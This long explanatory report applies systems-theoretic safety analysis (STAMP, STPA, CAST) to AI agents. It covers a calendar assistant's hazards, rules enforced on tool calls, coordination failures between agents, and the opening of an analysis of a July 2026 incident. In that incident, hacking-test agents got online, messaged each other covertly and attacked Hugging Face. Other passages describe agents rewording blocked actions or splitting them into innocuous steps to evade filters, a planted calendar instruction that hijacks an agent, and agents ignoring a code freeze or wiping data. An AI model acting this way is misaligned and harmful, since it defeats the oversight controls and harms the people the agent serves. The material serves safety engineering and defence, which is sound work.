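| Feedback | The tool's result | Incorrect | A backup tool reports success before it has finished |

Barrett and colleagues call their table preliminary. They built it by reasoning through the loop, not by counting incidents, so it cannot show which factors are common. It covers one simple control loop in a system already in operation and leaves out AI controllers, higher levels of management and interactions among several agents. An analyst who relied on it alone could miss, for example, the two sales agents that overwrite each other's stock record.

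In the original arrangement, the table describes the person in charge of an agent. That person may react too slowly, misjudge what the agent can do, or refuse to switch it off when they know they should, because the business depends on it. Most office agents are both controllers and controlled, since they operate a mailbox while a user directs them. At Replit, Lemkin issued the right command when he declared a freeze, but the agent did not follow it. STAMP treats that as a different cause from a missing command, and it needs a different remedy, such as software that enforces the freeze.

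### Two meanings of "control"

In STAMP, a controller may be a thermostat or a parliament, and the process it controls may or may not be hostile. Researchers in AI safety often use "control" more narrowly, for safeguards meant to prevent serious harm even if a model is deliberately trying to cause it. A typical concern is a coding agent that inserts hidden weaknesses into the software it writes. These safeguards are also controls in STAMP's sense, but most such controls have nothing to do with hostile models.

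"Loss of control" is even easier to misread. The *International AI Safety Report*, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, uses the phrase for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". In STAMP, control is lost whenever a system violates a safety constraint, so the email about a colleague's medical appointment counts as a loss of control. A company that has tested its agent only for sabotage may have done nothing about accidents like that one.

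### Safe systems from unreliable agents

If safety depends on the whole control structure, an unreliable agent need not make a system unsafe. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) argues this by analogy with how industries manage human error. Training cannot stop people from making mistakes, so critical industries design equipment, procedures and checks to make mistakes less likely or less harmful. Language-model agents make many comparable mistakes, so engineers could design around those too, without waiting for a model that never errs.

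To support the comparison, Bellay and colleagues match each item in the "dirty dozen", a list of twelve causes of human error from aircraft maintenance, to a counterpart in agents. An agent loses track of its instructions when its context grows too long, much as a tired mechanic forgets a step. An agent may also rely on what it learned in training over a newer document, just as a complacent mechanic ignores new information.

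Proposed remedies include restricting an agent's inputs and outputs to a narrow format that other software can check, and giving data-heavy subtasks to separate agents so that the main agent's context stays short. Another proposal is to have critic agents watch for dangerous plans, though the critics are also unreliable models.

This five-page position paper reports no experiments, and two of its examples are unpublished observations by one of its authors. Its argument is reasonable, but its comparison of AI with people has limits. A human employee who looks for loopholes works slowly and may fear losing the job. Barrett and colleagues caution that AI's speed, the pressure on it to optimise and the scale on which it can deceive may make it different in kind from people.

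### Whether outside constraints hold

The hardest premise to defend is that something outside the agent can enforce a constraint even when the agent finds actions that nobody foresaw. Bellay and colleagues give reasons to doubt it. When a policy blocks an action, an agent may rephrase it until a version gets through. If a filter misses one attempt in 20 and the attempts are independent, an agent that tries ten wordings has about a 40% chance of getting at least one past the filter. An agent can also divide a forbidden action into steps that each look harmless. Bellay and colleagues cite a theoretical result that nobody can strictly censor a model's output except in trivial cases, partly because a model can encode a forbidden message.

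These objections apply to controls that must interpret what the agent is doing, but much less to passive controls. No rewording will let an agent alter live records through a read-only copy like Replit's. The designer doesn't have to foresee the agent's plan, because the restriction blocks every plan that uses that route.

The designer still has to find the other routes, such as the overly powerful token at PocketOS or the command line that an agent in *Agents of Chaos* used to wipe its email setup. Nobody can list all the routes through a tool as general as a command line. Permissions also cannot express some constraints. For example, an assistant has to write to colleagues, and whether a sentence reveals a medical condition depends on what it means.

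An outside control can cause an accident by preventing a safe action. Leveson and Thomas describe aircraft software that prevents pilots from using thrust reversers in the air, since these are meant to slow the aircraft after touchdown. The software detected landings from signs such as weight on the wheels and how fast they were turning. On one very wet runway, the wheels slid over the water and the software did not detect the landing. The pilots could not use the reversers, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. Similarly, a rule that stops an agent from deleting files during a freeze might also stop it from removing a virus.

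STAMP's premise that safety depends on control rather than component reliability seems sound for constraints that an engineer can enforce by removing one of the agent's abilities, but doubtful for those that require judging what an action means. Enforcing those still depends a good deal on the agent's own reliability, so training a better model is part of making the system safe.

It is also unclear whether any structure could control an AI far more capable than its controllers. Barrett and colleagues do not settle this, but they suggest that modelling the controls could still show designers that they should not build the system. That would be valuable if the designers accepted that conclusion.

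### Whether such accidents can be prevented

Leveson took the term "system accident" from Perrow but applied it to accidents in which no part fails. With Dulac and Marais, she answered him on prevention by arguing that engineers can block a class of accidents without predicting each one. Engineers could have ensured that the English reactor never had catalyst without cooling water, even if they had not foreseen a low-oil signal at just the wrong moment.

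This is a strong reply, but it depends on somebody knowing which states are dangerous. The relief devices at Moerdijk were meant to limit the pressure, but they could not protect the plant from a reaction that nobody there expected.

Leveson shares Perrow's distrust of added safeguards. NASA once flight-tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, so that one could compensate for errors in the other. All the software problems in the tests came from the system that managed the two versions, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly.

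According to Leveson's STAMP model, any accident means that a controller did not enforce the constraints or that something did not follow the controller's commands. No accident could count against this, so it is more a definition than a discovery. Leveson originally made the more modest claim that systems theory is a useful way to analyse accidents. Researchers can test that claim by checking whether engineers who use systems theory find hazards that others miss.

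Leveson's and Perrow's views on drift are closer than they first appear. Leveson writes that the struggle for a good safety culture will never end, because the pressures against it never stop. So an organisation might be able to prevent each particular accident and still have one eventually. Perrow would abandon or redesign the most dangerous technologies, while Leveson would have the organisation keep checking and repairing its controls for as long as the system runs.

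## Using STPA to find hazards in a tool-using agent

Engineers apply STAMP to a design using STPA, which Leveson and Thomas divide into four steps. The analyst defines the losses and hazards, models the control structure, identifies commands that could be unsafe, and works out what might cause them. The meeting assistant that Doshi et al. describe, which told coworkers about a user's medical appointment, is small enough to take through all four steps.

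The assistant checks for clashes after each calendar edit. Its three tools are `update_event`, `send_email` and `list_events`, which returns every event with its details. Doshi and colleagues adapted STPA to go straight from what people value to requirements, skipping the control structure and the table of unsafe commands. The control structure, table and loss scenarios below follow the handbook's method and do not come from their paper.

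### Losses, hazards and constraints

The analyst begins by asking who has a stake in the system and what they value, then turns each value into a loss. Doshi and colleagues do this for the user, who values privacy, and for the other people at a meeting, who value timely news of changes. They also mention that the agent might overwrite an important event, which suggests a third loss:

- **L-1:** Private information reaches someone who has no right to it.
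- **L-2:** Someone misses a meeting because news of a change is late or wrong.
- **L-3:** The user misses an important appointment.

A loss should not name a part or a cause. An analyst who wrote "the model reveals a title" as a loss might never check whether the calendar's notifications reveal it too.

Each hazard names the system, a condition to prevent, and the losses that could follow:

- **H-1:** The meeting system discloses event details to someone who is not entitled to them [L-1].
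- **H-2:** The meeting system leaves attendees expecting a different time from the one in the calendar [L-2].
- **H-3:** The meeting system loses or misplaces a commitment that the user still has [L-2, L-3].

Leveson and Thomas advise keeping this list to about seven to ten hazards. They also advise leaving out the word "unsafe", because the hazards are supposed to define what unsafe means.

To get the safety constraints, the analyst inverts the hazards:

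- **SC-1:** The meeting system must disclose event details only to people entitled to them [H-1].
- **SC-2:** The meeting system must keep attendees' expectations and the calendar in agreement [H-2].
- **SC-3:** The meeting system must keep every current commitment at its correct time [H-3].

A constraint can also cover what happens after a hazard occurs. If attendees have the wrong time, for example, the system must detect this and correct it before the meeting starts. No constraint of this kind works as well for a leak, because Bob will still know what he has read.

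None of these constraints specifies a solution, because an analyst who chose one this early might overlook a better one.

### The control structure

A control structure shows who can command whom, with the most authority at the top. Commands go down and feedback comes up. The assistant's has four levels:

- The company writes the agent's instructions and chooses its tools. It gets back logs and complaints.
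- The user makes requests and approves proposals. The agent returns proposals and summaries.
- The agent changes events and sends emails. Its tools return event details and report whether each call succeeded.
- At the bottom are the calendar and the attendees' plans, which the agent's commands change.

An arrow in this structure means only that a command is possible. It doesn't mean that the controller below will obey.

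Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the structure can be enough to expose a flaw, and here it exposes two. First, Doshi and colleagues imagine the agent negotiating over email, but none of its three tools can read a reply, so the agent will not find out if Bob answers that he is busy at three. Second, the user approved the new time without seeing the email, and so had no feedback about the part of the plan that caused the harm.

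To find missing feedback systematically, the analyst lists each controller's responsibilities and asks what it needs to know to meet them:

| The agent's responsibility | What it needs to know | Available feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Move the right event | Which events clash, and which one the user agreed to move | Event details and the user's answer |
| Tell every attendee | Who is attending, and whether each message arrived | Event details, but nothing about delivery |
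| Keep private details out of emails | What each recipient may see | None, unless the event details include it |

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives four conditions for control, taken from the cybernetics researcher W. Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a way to find out the system's state, and a model of the system. The assistant can have the goal of protecting privacy and can choose its words, but it has no dependable way to find out what is private. A better language model would still have to guess from an event's title, though it would guess more accurately.

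### Unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context, assuming the worst about the environment. The context is essential because designers would leave out a command that was always unsafe. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types: the controller fails to give a needed command, gives a command when it should not, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or too short a time.

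| Command | Not given | Given | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `update_event` | The agent does not move a meeting after telling attendees it has moved [H-2] | The agent moves the treatment appointment when the user agreed to move the work meeting [H-3] | The agent moves a meeting after attendees have set off for it [H-2] | Not applicable |
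| `send_email` | The agent does not email an attendee after moving a meeting [H-2] | The agent emails an attendee private details of another event [H-1] | The agent emails a new time before the calendar has accepted the change [H-2] | Not applicable |

The last column is empty because each tool call is a single command with no duration. If the agent moves a meeting for one week and never moves it back, the missing second update belongs in the "not given" column.

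Commands with inputs need extra care, because the right command can include too much or too little information. For example, an email about a schedule change might reveal the reason for the change or omit the new time. The analyst also includes commands that an existing safeguard is supposed to catch, since the safeguard might not work. The leak would therefore stay in the table even if the user were asked to approve emails.

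Leveson and Thomas describe the four types as "provably complete". This claim applies to the categories, and an analyst can still leave a cell incomplete by not thinking of a context. The table above has one entry per cell, but a real analysis would have more, particularly if a second agent worked on the same calendar.

Inverting each entry gives a constraint on the agent. For example, the agent must email every attendee after moving a meeting and must not announce a new time until the calendar has accepted it.

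### Loss scenarios

The last step is to explain how an unsafe command could come about. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing factors on their own, such as "timeout" or "wrong label", because a list doesn't show how they combine. A scenario should instead briefly explain how the factors lead to the unsafe command.

The leaking email could happen in at least three ways:

1. The agent calls `list_events`, which puts both clashing events into its context. Its instructions tell it to explain changes to attendees but set no limit on the explanation, so it gives Bob the real reason.
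2. The instructions forbid private details, but the appointment's title is "Thursday group". The user has marked it as private in the calendar. The developer of `list_events` did not include that setting in the output, so the agent treats the support group as an ordinary meeting.
3. A stranger sends the user an invitation whose description tells the agent to include the day's events in its next email. The agent follows the planted instruction.

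Better instructions would help with the unlimited explanation but not with the support group, where the tool has to pass along the privacy setting. Neither change would reliably stop the planted instruction. To do that, something other than the model has to check the email.

The missing email has different causes. The calendar might move the meeting, but if its reply to the agent times out, the agent may assume that nothing changed and email nobody. Or the agent might reach its token limit after updating the calendar but before sending the last email.

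STPA also covers cases where a controller gives a correct command but the command has no effect. The agent emails Bob and the mail service accepts the message, but it bounces because Bob's address is out of date. Bob still expects the old time, although the agent did everything its developer asked. A rule that only counted calls to `send_email` would record a success, so the agent needs a tool that reports failed deliveries.

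Doshi and colleagues' shorter method produced two requirements, which cover the email that leaks information and the missing email. Neither requirement would stop the agent from moving the wrong event or announcing a change that the calendar then rejects. Filling in the table revealed both of these hazards with little effort. The comparison is not quite fair, since their paper is five pages long and uses the assistant only as an illustration.

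*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the table to a real tool that uses a language model to help with hazard analysis. The tool's controllers include the model, a gate for exporting reports and an on-call engineer. The analysis found hazards such as the tool emailing a report before anyone had resolved the report's validation errors. The developers turned the hazards into constraints and linked the resulting principles to the points in the code that enforce them.

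### From requirements to rules on tool calls

Doshi and colleagues set two requirements for the agent. Its notification emails must contain only essential event details, and no private information unless the user explicitly authorises it. It must also promptly notify all other attendees whenever it updates an event. A model can try to follow these requirements, but no program can verify "essential" or "promptly", so Doshi and colleagues rewrite each requirement as a rule about tool calls.

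The privacy requirement becomes a rule about data flow. Event details are private to people who are not attending, and information derived from other information is at least as private as its sources. An email must not contain anything private to its recipient. One way to write this is to let R(x) be the set of people who may read x. If the agent composes a text from x and y, then

R(text) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

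and the agent may send the text to a person only if that person is in R(text). Only the user may read about the treatment, while the user and Bob may both read about their meeting. The intersection contains only the user, so an email that draws on both events cannot go to Bob. *APPA* (2026), a system for controlling data flow in agents, combines labels in a similar way. It intersects one part of the two labels and takes the lower of two values for the other part.

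The notification requirement becomes a rule about order. Each `update_event` call must be directly followed by one `send_email` call to every attendee.

A program needs labels on tools and data to apply such rules. MCP, the common standard for connecting tools, has only optional hints. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites four of them, which cover whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy data, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it reaches the outside world. None covers whether the data is confidential. Doshi and colleagues propose compulsory labels that cover at least a tool's capabilities, the confidentiality of its data, and whether its output is trustworthy. A server can also answer "unsure", for example when it cannot tell whether a title identifies somebody, and the program then asks the user.

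Doshi and colleagues then sort the rules into four tiers:

| Tier | What the program does | Example for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Refuses the call | Private data flowing into `send_email` |
| Require | Insists on a call | One email to each attendee after an update |
| Allow | Lets the call through without asking | The first notice to each attendee after an update |
| Confirm | Asks the user | An email that may need to include private information |

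A program outside the agent would intercept each call and check it before running the tool. This works well for blocking calls, because the program can refuse to run them. A required call is harder to enforce, because the program can't make a model write an email. It could refuse all other calls until the agent has notified everyone, but if the agent just stops, Bob still doesn't know that his meeting has moved. The program would then have to send a standard message itself or undo the change.

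### Conflicts between the two rules

The privacy rule requires the agent to withhold information and the notification rule requires it to send some, so the two can conflict. Doshi and colleagues suggest that a cautious developer could block `send_email` whenever the agent has called `list_events`. But the agent must list the events to find the clash. After it moves the meeting, the block stops it from sending Bob the required email, so he turns up at twelve for a meeting that is now at three.

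Tracking individual pieces of data is less crude, but the new meeting time is itself derived from private information, because the agent chose three o'clock partly because of the treatment at twelve. Read literally, the privacy rule forbids telling Bob when his own meeting is. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, a follow-up by much of the same team, that such indirect flows make strict enforcement difficult. In practice, somebody has to declare that the agent may release the new time.

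Doshi and colleagues offer several ways around the conflict. The agent could hide unrelated events from its context before writing the email, or use an approved template with blanks for the meeting and the new time. I would choose a template for a notice this simple, but it would not let the agent negotiate. The program could also ask the user, but Bob would hear late if the user took hours to answer, which might happen.

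The order of the checks matters too. If the program checks the draft email before it lets the agent move the meeting, the meeting stays at its original time when the program refuses the email. The user still has a clash to sort out, but Bob has the same meeting time as the calendar and the treatment stays private.

### What the Alloy check proves

Doshi and colleagues tested their design in Alloy, a modelling language based on first-order relational logic. Their model describes the tools, the messages and the steps of a run, with labels for confidentiality and integrity. They defined a leak as a state in which private data reaches an unauthorised tool. They also modelled the safeguards, such as user confirmation, that must come before certain steps.

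Alloy then searched every possible run up to a fixed length. Without the rules, it quickly found runs in which the agent leaked private data in an external email. With the rules, it found no such runs, but it still found useful ones in which the agent created an event, rescheduled it and emailed the participants. These useful runs show that the rules do not simply block every call, which would also prevent every leak.

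The search is exhaustive only within its bound. Three tools allow 363 different sequences of one to five calls, not counting different inputs and labels. A check limited to five calls would cover all of these but miss a leak that needed a sixth. Doshi and colleagues write that violations "cannot occur with the given tools", which is a little too strong for a bounded search. The check is still worth doing because short runs reveal many design errors.

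The check also applies to handwritten models. If the real email tool sends a copy to the user's secretary and the model omits this, Alloy cannot find the resulting leak.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) removes the bound for one part of the problem, the evaluation of rules. It writes its rules in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and proves that the code evaluating them gives the right answer for every possible history of tool calls. This is a stronger guarantee about the evaluator, but it does not show that the rules are the right ones.

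Both approaches depend on correct labels. If a tool labels the treatment appointment "public", the program lets the email through without breaking any rule. Doshi and colleagues think a company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but they would limit other tools to those from trusted vendors or require certification. APPA also relies on each tool's declared description being correct, and its formal guarantees don't cover faulty tools.

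### Rules in working agents

Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that intercepts tool calls, but others have since built similar ones. In *Sapien* (2026), the software around an agent sends each proposed call to a policy engine for approval. If the call goes ahead, the software reports the result so that the engine can update its state. If the engine refuses the call, it reports to the agent which input broke which condition. Sapien generates its policy from the user's request, which suits varied tasks. Hong and colleagues are wary of task-specific policies, because a model that writes the rules brings back the unreliability the rules were meant to remove.

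Hong and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much such rules can cover. They identified 126 relevant requirements in the policies for an airline agent, an in-car voice assistant and a medical records assistant. A program could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. Most needed only a simple check, for example that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Only five needed rules about order or data flow.

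The meeting assistant is therefore unusual, since both its rules are of these more demanding kinds. But people may also tend to leave such rules out of the policies they write. All five came from the medical policy, which a language model and an automated STPA tool produced, and none came from the two policies that people wrote.

The STPA tool proposed 5,138 requirements for the medical assistant, so many that Hong and colleagues took a random sample of 4% to keep the work manageable. At a minute each, a person would need about 86 hours to read the full set.

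They then ran the agents with and without the checks. In the runs without checks, they counted how often an agent broke a rule that was in its instructions and that a program could have enforced.

| Agent and model | Runs that broke a rule, no checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
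| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks, no run could break these rules, because the checks refused every call that would have done so. The agents still completed at least as many tasks as without them. The improvement was statistically significant for the car and medical agents but not for the airline agent, which had only 50 tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal with a reason lets the agent try a safer way instead of finishing with a wrong result.

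GPT-4o and GPT-5 are both well behind the current models, which may break fewer rules. A lower rate of rule-breaking would weaken the case for checks in settings where mistakes do little harm. It would matter less for a hospital, where even one leaked database is unacceptable.

The other 33 requirements concerned things like tone, invented facts and common sense. A developer can sometimes replace one with a cruder rule that a program can check. For example, "Do not offer compensation unless the customer asks" could become a rule that blocks the compensation tool until the customer replies with exactly "compensation". That rule is enforceable but would annoy a customer who asks for "a refund for my trouble". *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, does not cover rules about what an agent may say.

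### Agents with general tools

The guarantees are hardest to get for general-purpose agents. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 sets of tests for the safety and security of agents. None of the 55 for general-purpose agents stated rules for the agent's behaviour across tasks that were precise enough to verify, while five of the 25 for agents in a particular field did. An airline's developers can list what its agent must not do to a ticket, but nobody can write such a list for an agent that might be asked to do anything on a computer.

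General tools also make individual rules harder to check. *Tether* (2026), another policy engine, includes an example rule that forbids uploading a file copied from any server on a list unless the agent has rewritten the file since. If the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files, the engine can follow the file from call to call. If the agent uses a command line, the engine receives only a string of text for each command and can enforce the rule only approximately. For example, an agent could copy the file with a short script that the rule's author never considered.

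Narrower tools can help even without enforced rules. In Hong and colleagues' medical test, the agent broke a rule in 39% of runs when it had two general tools for sending web requests. When they replaced these with eight tools for specific jobs, the figure fell to 23%. The share of tasks completed also fell, from 64% to 59%, but rose to 67% once they added the checks.

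## When several controllers act on the same process

The table of unsafe commands for the meeting assistant covered one agent's commands, each considered separately. If a second controller acts on the same calendar, two commands that are each safe alone can be dangerous together, and an analyst who studies the controllers separately may miss the danger.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute almost second by second.

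Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet, under the direction of an air traffic controller in Zurich. Both carried TCAS, a cockpit system that detects nearby aircraft and instructs the crew to climb or descend if they might collide. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller began telling the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly. Seven seconds later, as they pushed the nose down, TCAS instructed them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the instruction to climb, but the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated his order, and both aircraft kept descending until they collided at 34,890 feet.

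Either descent alone would probably have prevented the collision, since an aircraft that had stayed at 36,000 feet would have been about 1,100 feet above the other one:

| | Boeing stays level | Boeing descends |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev stays level** | Collision course | About 1,100 feet apart |
| **Tupolev descends** | About 1,100 feet apart | Collision |

The controller had two aircraft at the same height and told one to descend, which makes sense if the other stays level. TCAS advised one crew to climb and the other to descend, a solution that depends on both crews obeying. But TCAS received no information about the controller's order, and he could learn of its advice only if a crew radioed him. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 13 seconds before the collision.

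The accident is only partly a case of controllers who each acted acceptably. The BFU lists as immediate causes that the air traffic controller noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew flew against the TCAS advice. It also found that the controller's employer had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while a colleague rested. But the crew had no clear rule to follow, because the international and national regulations on TCAS and the manufacturer's and airlines' procedures for it were incomplete and partly contradictory.

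### Coordination as something to analyse

Ordinary STPA can record this hazard because every unsafe control action includes a context. An analyst could write that the controller orders a descent when TCAS has told the other aircraft to descend. But the analyst has to think of that context first, and the four types of unsafe action don't prompt them to look at a different controller's commands.

In his MIT thesis, *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (2017), which Leveson supervised, Johnson argues that when decisions depend on one another, safety comes partly from coordination. He adds steps to STPA in which the analyst asks how coordination could lead to unsafe commands, using four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements of coordination as a guide. He extends CAST in the same way.

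For the Überlingen collision, this means examining the links between controllers as well as the controllers themselves. TCAS gave the two crews compatible advice, but TCAS and the controller on the ground were not coordinated. An analyst who examined only the cockpit equipment would have missed this.

Johnson tested the STPA version on plans to fly unmanned aircraft alongside military and civil traffic, and found hazardous scenarios and recommendations that the official hazard analysis did not include. He applied the CAST version to one of the Patriot friendly-fire accidents of 2003 and found influences that the official reports had not identified. Both results are encouraging, but Johnson invented the method and did the analyses himself, and in the Patriot case he already knew how the accident ended. A second careful analysis of almost any system will also find something new, whatever the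 method.

*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, a later study by other researchers, applies the method to a Norwegian military programme that certifies people to fly several drones at once. Observers had recorded poor communication, confusion about roles and mismatched intentions between operators and drones. The analysts translated these observations into unsafe control actions.

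### Unsafe combinations of commands

*Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) extends the analysis from single commands to combinations of commands. The analyst identifies which commands each team member gives or withholds, and in what context the combination leads to a hazard.

Suppose two controllers can each give two commands. Each controller either gives or withholds each command, which makes four yes-or-no choices and 2⁴ = 16 combinations. For n controllers and m commands, the number is

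2^(n × m)

The analyst needs a separate table for timing. When two controllers each give a command, the analyst asks whether the start or end of one command comes before or after the start or end of the other. This gives eight orderings, such as one command ending before the other begins.

The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Ten agents with two commands each have 2²⁰, or just over a million. In his doctoral thesis, Kopeikin (2024) deals with this using an algorithm that automates part of the search and relies on abstraction, which means ignoring details until they matter. As a simple illustration, an analyst could first ask only whether none, one or several of the ten agents give each command, which makes nine cases for two commands. The analyst would then work out which agents are involved only for the cases that look dangerous. However, a case that looks harmless at this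 level can still be dangerous for one particular pair of agents.

Kopeikin wants the search to cover gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. A gap might mean that nobody gives a necessary command because each controller expects another to do it. An overlap might mean that two controllers both act where only one should. A transfer can go wrong if one controller gives up authority before the other has taken over. The two descents at Überlingen look most like a mismatch.

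The analyst then has to explain how each dangerous combination could arise. Kopeikin and colleagues first consider what could lead each controller to play its part in the combination, and the factors inside that controller. They then examine nine features of teamwork, including coordination between peers, shared authority, and whether the controllers' process models agree. Several of these features concern changes during operation, such as members joining or leaving the team or losing contact with one another. Finally, they consider other causes, such as bad feedback.

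To see whether engineers needed all this, they classified 101 interactions from the aerospace literature. They found more complex teamwork in systems still being designed than in those in service, but caution that the sample does not represent all systems. Kopeikin later applied the full method to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. Comparing analyses of the same system is better than comparing analyses of different ones, but the study has the same weakness as Johnson's, because the analyst had also developed the method.

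### Two agents and one meeting

In this invented example, Ana and Carl work for different companies, and each has an agent that manages their calendar. Ana's agent keeps her mornings free, and Carl's keeps his afternoons free. Both agents may move meetings without asking. Both follow the notification rule from the previous section, so an agent that moves a meeting must email every attendee.

A meeting with five attendees is set for ten o'clock. Ana's agent moves it to two and emails all five. Carl's agent finds a meeting in his afternoon, moves it back to ten and emails all five again. If the agents make two moves a minute between them, they send

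2 × 60 × 5 = 600 emails an hour

and each attendee gets 120 of them. Both agents have obeyed their rules. Each email was correct when the agent sent it and contained nothing private. The four-tier rules for the meeting assistant would have let every email through, because each was the first notice to that attendee after an update.

A good model might detect after a few rounds that something was wrong. But if every calendar change starts a new run, the agent may begin with an empty context and treat each move as the first.

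With two agents and two commands (move the meeting, notify the attendees), there are 16 combinations. Four of them show how differently a pair can go wrong:

| Ana's agent | Carl's agent | Unsafe when |
|---|---|---|
| Moves and notifies | Moves and notifies | The agents want different times |
| Moves only | Does neither | Ana's agent expects Carl's to send the notice |
| Notifies only | Moves and notifies | Ana's agent announces the old time |
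| Does neither | Does neither | The room is closed and each agent expects the other to act |

The timing table shows another hazard. If Carl's agent starts its move before Ana's agent finishes sending emails, some attendees may read the notices in the wrong order and come at the wrong time.

### The missing constraint

The obvious way to stop the flood is to limit the emails. But the agents would keep moving the meeting, and attendees would no longer hear about it. Limiting the moves is better, though not enough. At one move an hour, the agents would still send 120 emails a day and never settle on a time. They disagree, and nothing in the system resolves the disagreement. The missing constraint, which continues the numbering of the earlier analysis, is therefore:

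- **SC-4:** The meeting system must not let agents reverse one another's changes to a meeting unless someone entitled to decide has done so [H-2].

Ana's developer could add this rule to her agent alone. That would end the exchange, but Ana would lose every dispute with Carl, so each developer has a reason to let the other add the rule. If a third person's agent joined the meeting without the rule, it could start the same exchange with Carl's agent.

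The shared calendar is a better place for the constraint because every agent has to go through it to move the meeting. It could accept changes only from the meeting's organiser and treat everyone else's as proposals. Many calendars already offer this arrangement to people. However, nobody could then move the meeting if the organiser were ill and the room closed, which is the gap in the last row of the table. The organiser would need a deputy, and the calendar would need a rule for when the deputy takes over. The calendar would also have to stop an agent from cancelling the meeting and creating a new one at a different time.

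At Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew received both commands, so they needed a rule about which to obey. Code7700's *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*, on a pilot's website, explains that pilots who learned to use TCAS in the United States had always followed it over air traffic control. The international aviation body, ICAO, now agrees. This rule doesn't require the air traffic controller and TCAS to exchange information, so it is much cheaper than connecting them.

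### What is harder with AI agents

An aircraft's crew is known before take-off, so an analyst can give each member a column in the table. An orchestrating program, however, may create agents as needed during a task. Kopeikin's method allows for members who join and leave, but someone still has to specify what a new member may do. The most practical approach is probably to analyse types of agent, such as "any agent that can move a meeting", and to prevent the orchestrator from creating an agent of a type nobody has analysed. This would give up some of the flexibility that makes such programs attractive.

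Agents also often have no common owner. The same is true of cars that coordinate on the road. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) points out that different companies may design the cars, although their safety depends on how they interact. Ana's company could analyse her agent thoroughly without knowing that Carl's existed. Kopeikin and colleagues have one category for controllers that "meet in field" rather than being planned together, and another for controllers with mixed motives. An analyst can use these categories to decide what to look for, but Carl's company would still not have to disclose its agent's instructions.

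Aviation has this problem too. In the Überlingen collision, the Boeing was registered in Bahrain, the Tupolev was Russian and the air traffic controller worked in Switzerland. Although ICAO existed to give them common rules, the rules for TCAS contradicted one another. AI agents have fewer common rules. The Model Context Protocol specifies how an agent calls a tool, but not which of two agents must give way.

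Unplanned communication channels are perhaps the hardest of these problems. An air crew and a controller communicate mainly through known equipment, so an engineer can draw each link. Agents can communicate through anything that one can write and another can read. If Ana's agent adds "do not move this meeting" to the event's description, Carl's agent might treat the note as information, obey it as an instruction or ignore it. The calendar's designers meant the field for an agenda, so the link would not appear in a control structure drawn from the system's documentation. An analyst can look for such channels by listing every place where one agent can write and another can read, unless the agents have a command line.

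Agents are easier to study than aircrews in one respect, because a developer can run two of them against a copy of a calendar thousands of times overnight. Such a test would quickly reveal the exchange of emails if it included an agent like Carl's.

### Published analyses of AI systems

Nobody seems to have published a full analysis of unsafe combinations for a team of language-model agents, although one may have escaped notice. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* comes fairly close, because the tool it examines has several controllers, including a layer that validates the model's output and a voting harness. Some of the hazards the paper identifies involve mismatches over time or between parts, such as governing principles that change between runs. But the analysis uses the standard table, and only one of the controllers is a language model.

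*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) also follows the standard steps. Barrett and colleagues left interactions among several agents out of their table of causal factors, and they have not yet fully addressed systems with no single controller. The exchange between Ana's and Carl's agents involves interacting agents and has no single controller.

Two agents from different developers, sharing one calendar, would be enough for a first full analysis to test whether the 16 combinations lead analysts to hazards that separate tables for each agent miss. To avoid the weakness in Johnson's and Kopeikin's comparisons, the analysts would have to be people who did not invent the method, and a second group would have to spend the same number of hours using ordinary STPA.

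## Using CAST to explain the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran agents in a test of how well its models could hack. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but some got online and found an unplanned way to exchange messages, much as Ana's and Carl's agents could through a calendar. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and agents broke into parts of its systems.

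Two detailed accounts of the incident appeared in August. OpenAI published a technical report on what happened and how the company responded. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

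The CAST analysis below takes its facts from these two accounts, but the control structure and the judgements about each controller are original to this report.

### The five steps of CAST

Leveson set out the method in a handbook in 2019. Ecosyste.ms' *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)* summarises its steps:

1. Collect the facts. The analyst defines the system, the loss, the hazards and the safety constraints, describes the events without blame, and examines the equipment and its safeguards.
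2. Model the control structure that existed to prevent the hazard.
3. Ask of each controller what it contributed and why its actions seemed right at the time.
4. Look for flaws in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication or changes that nobody took into account.
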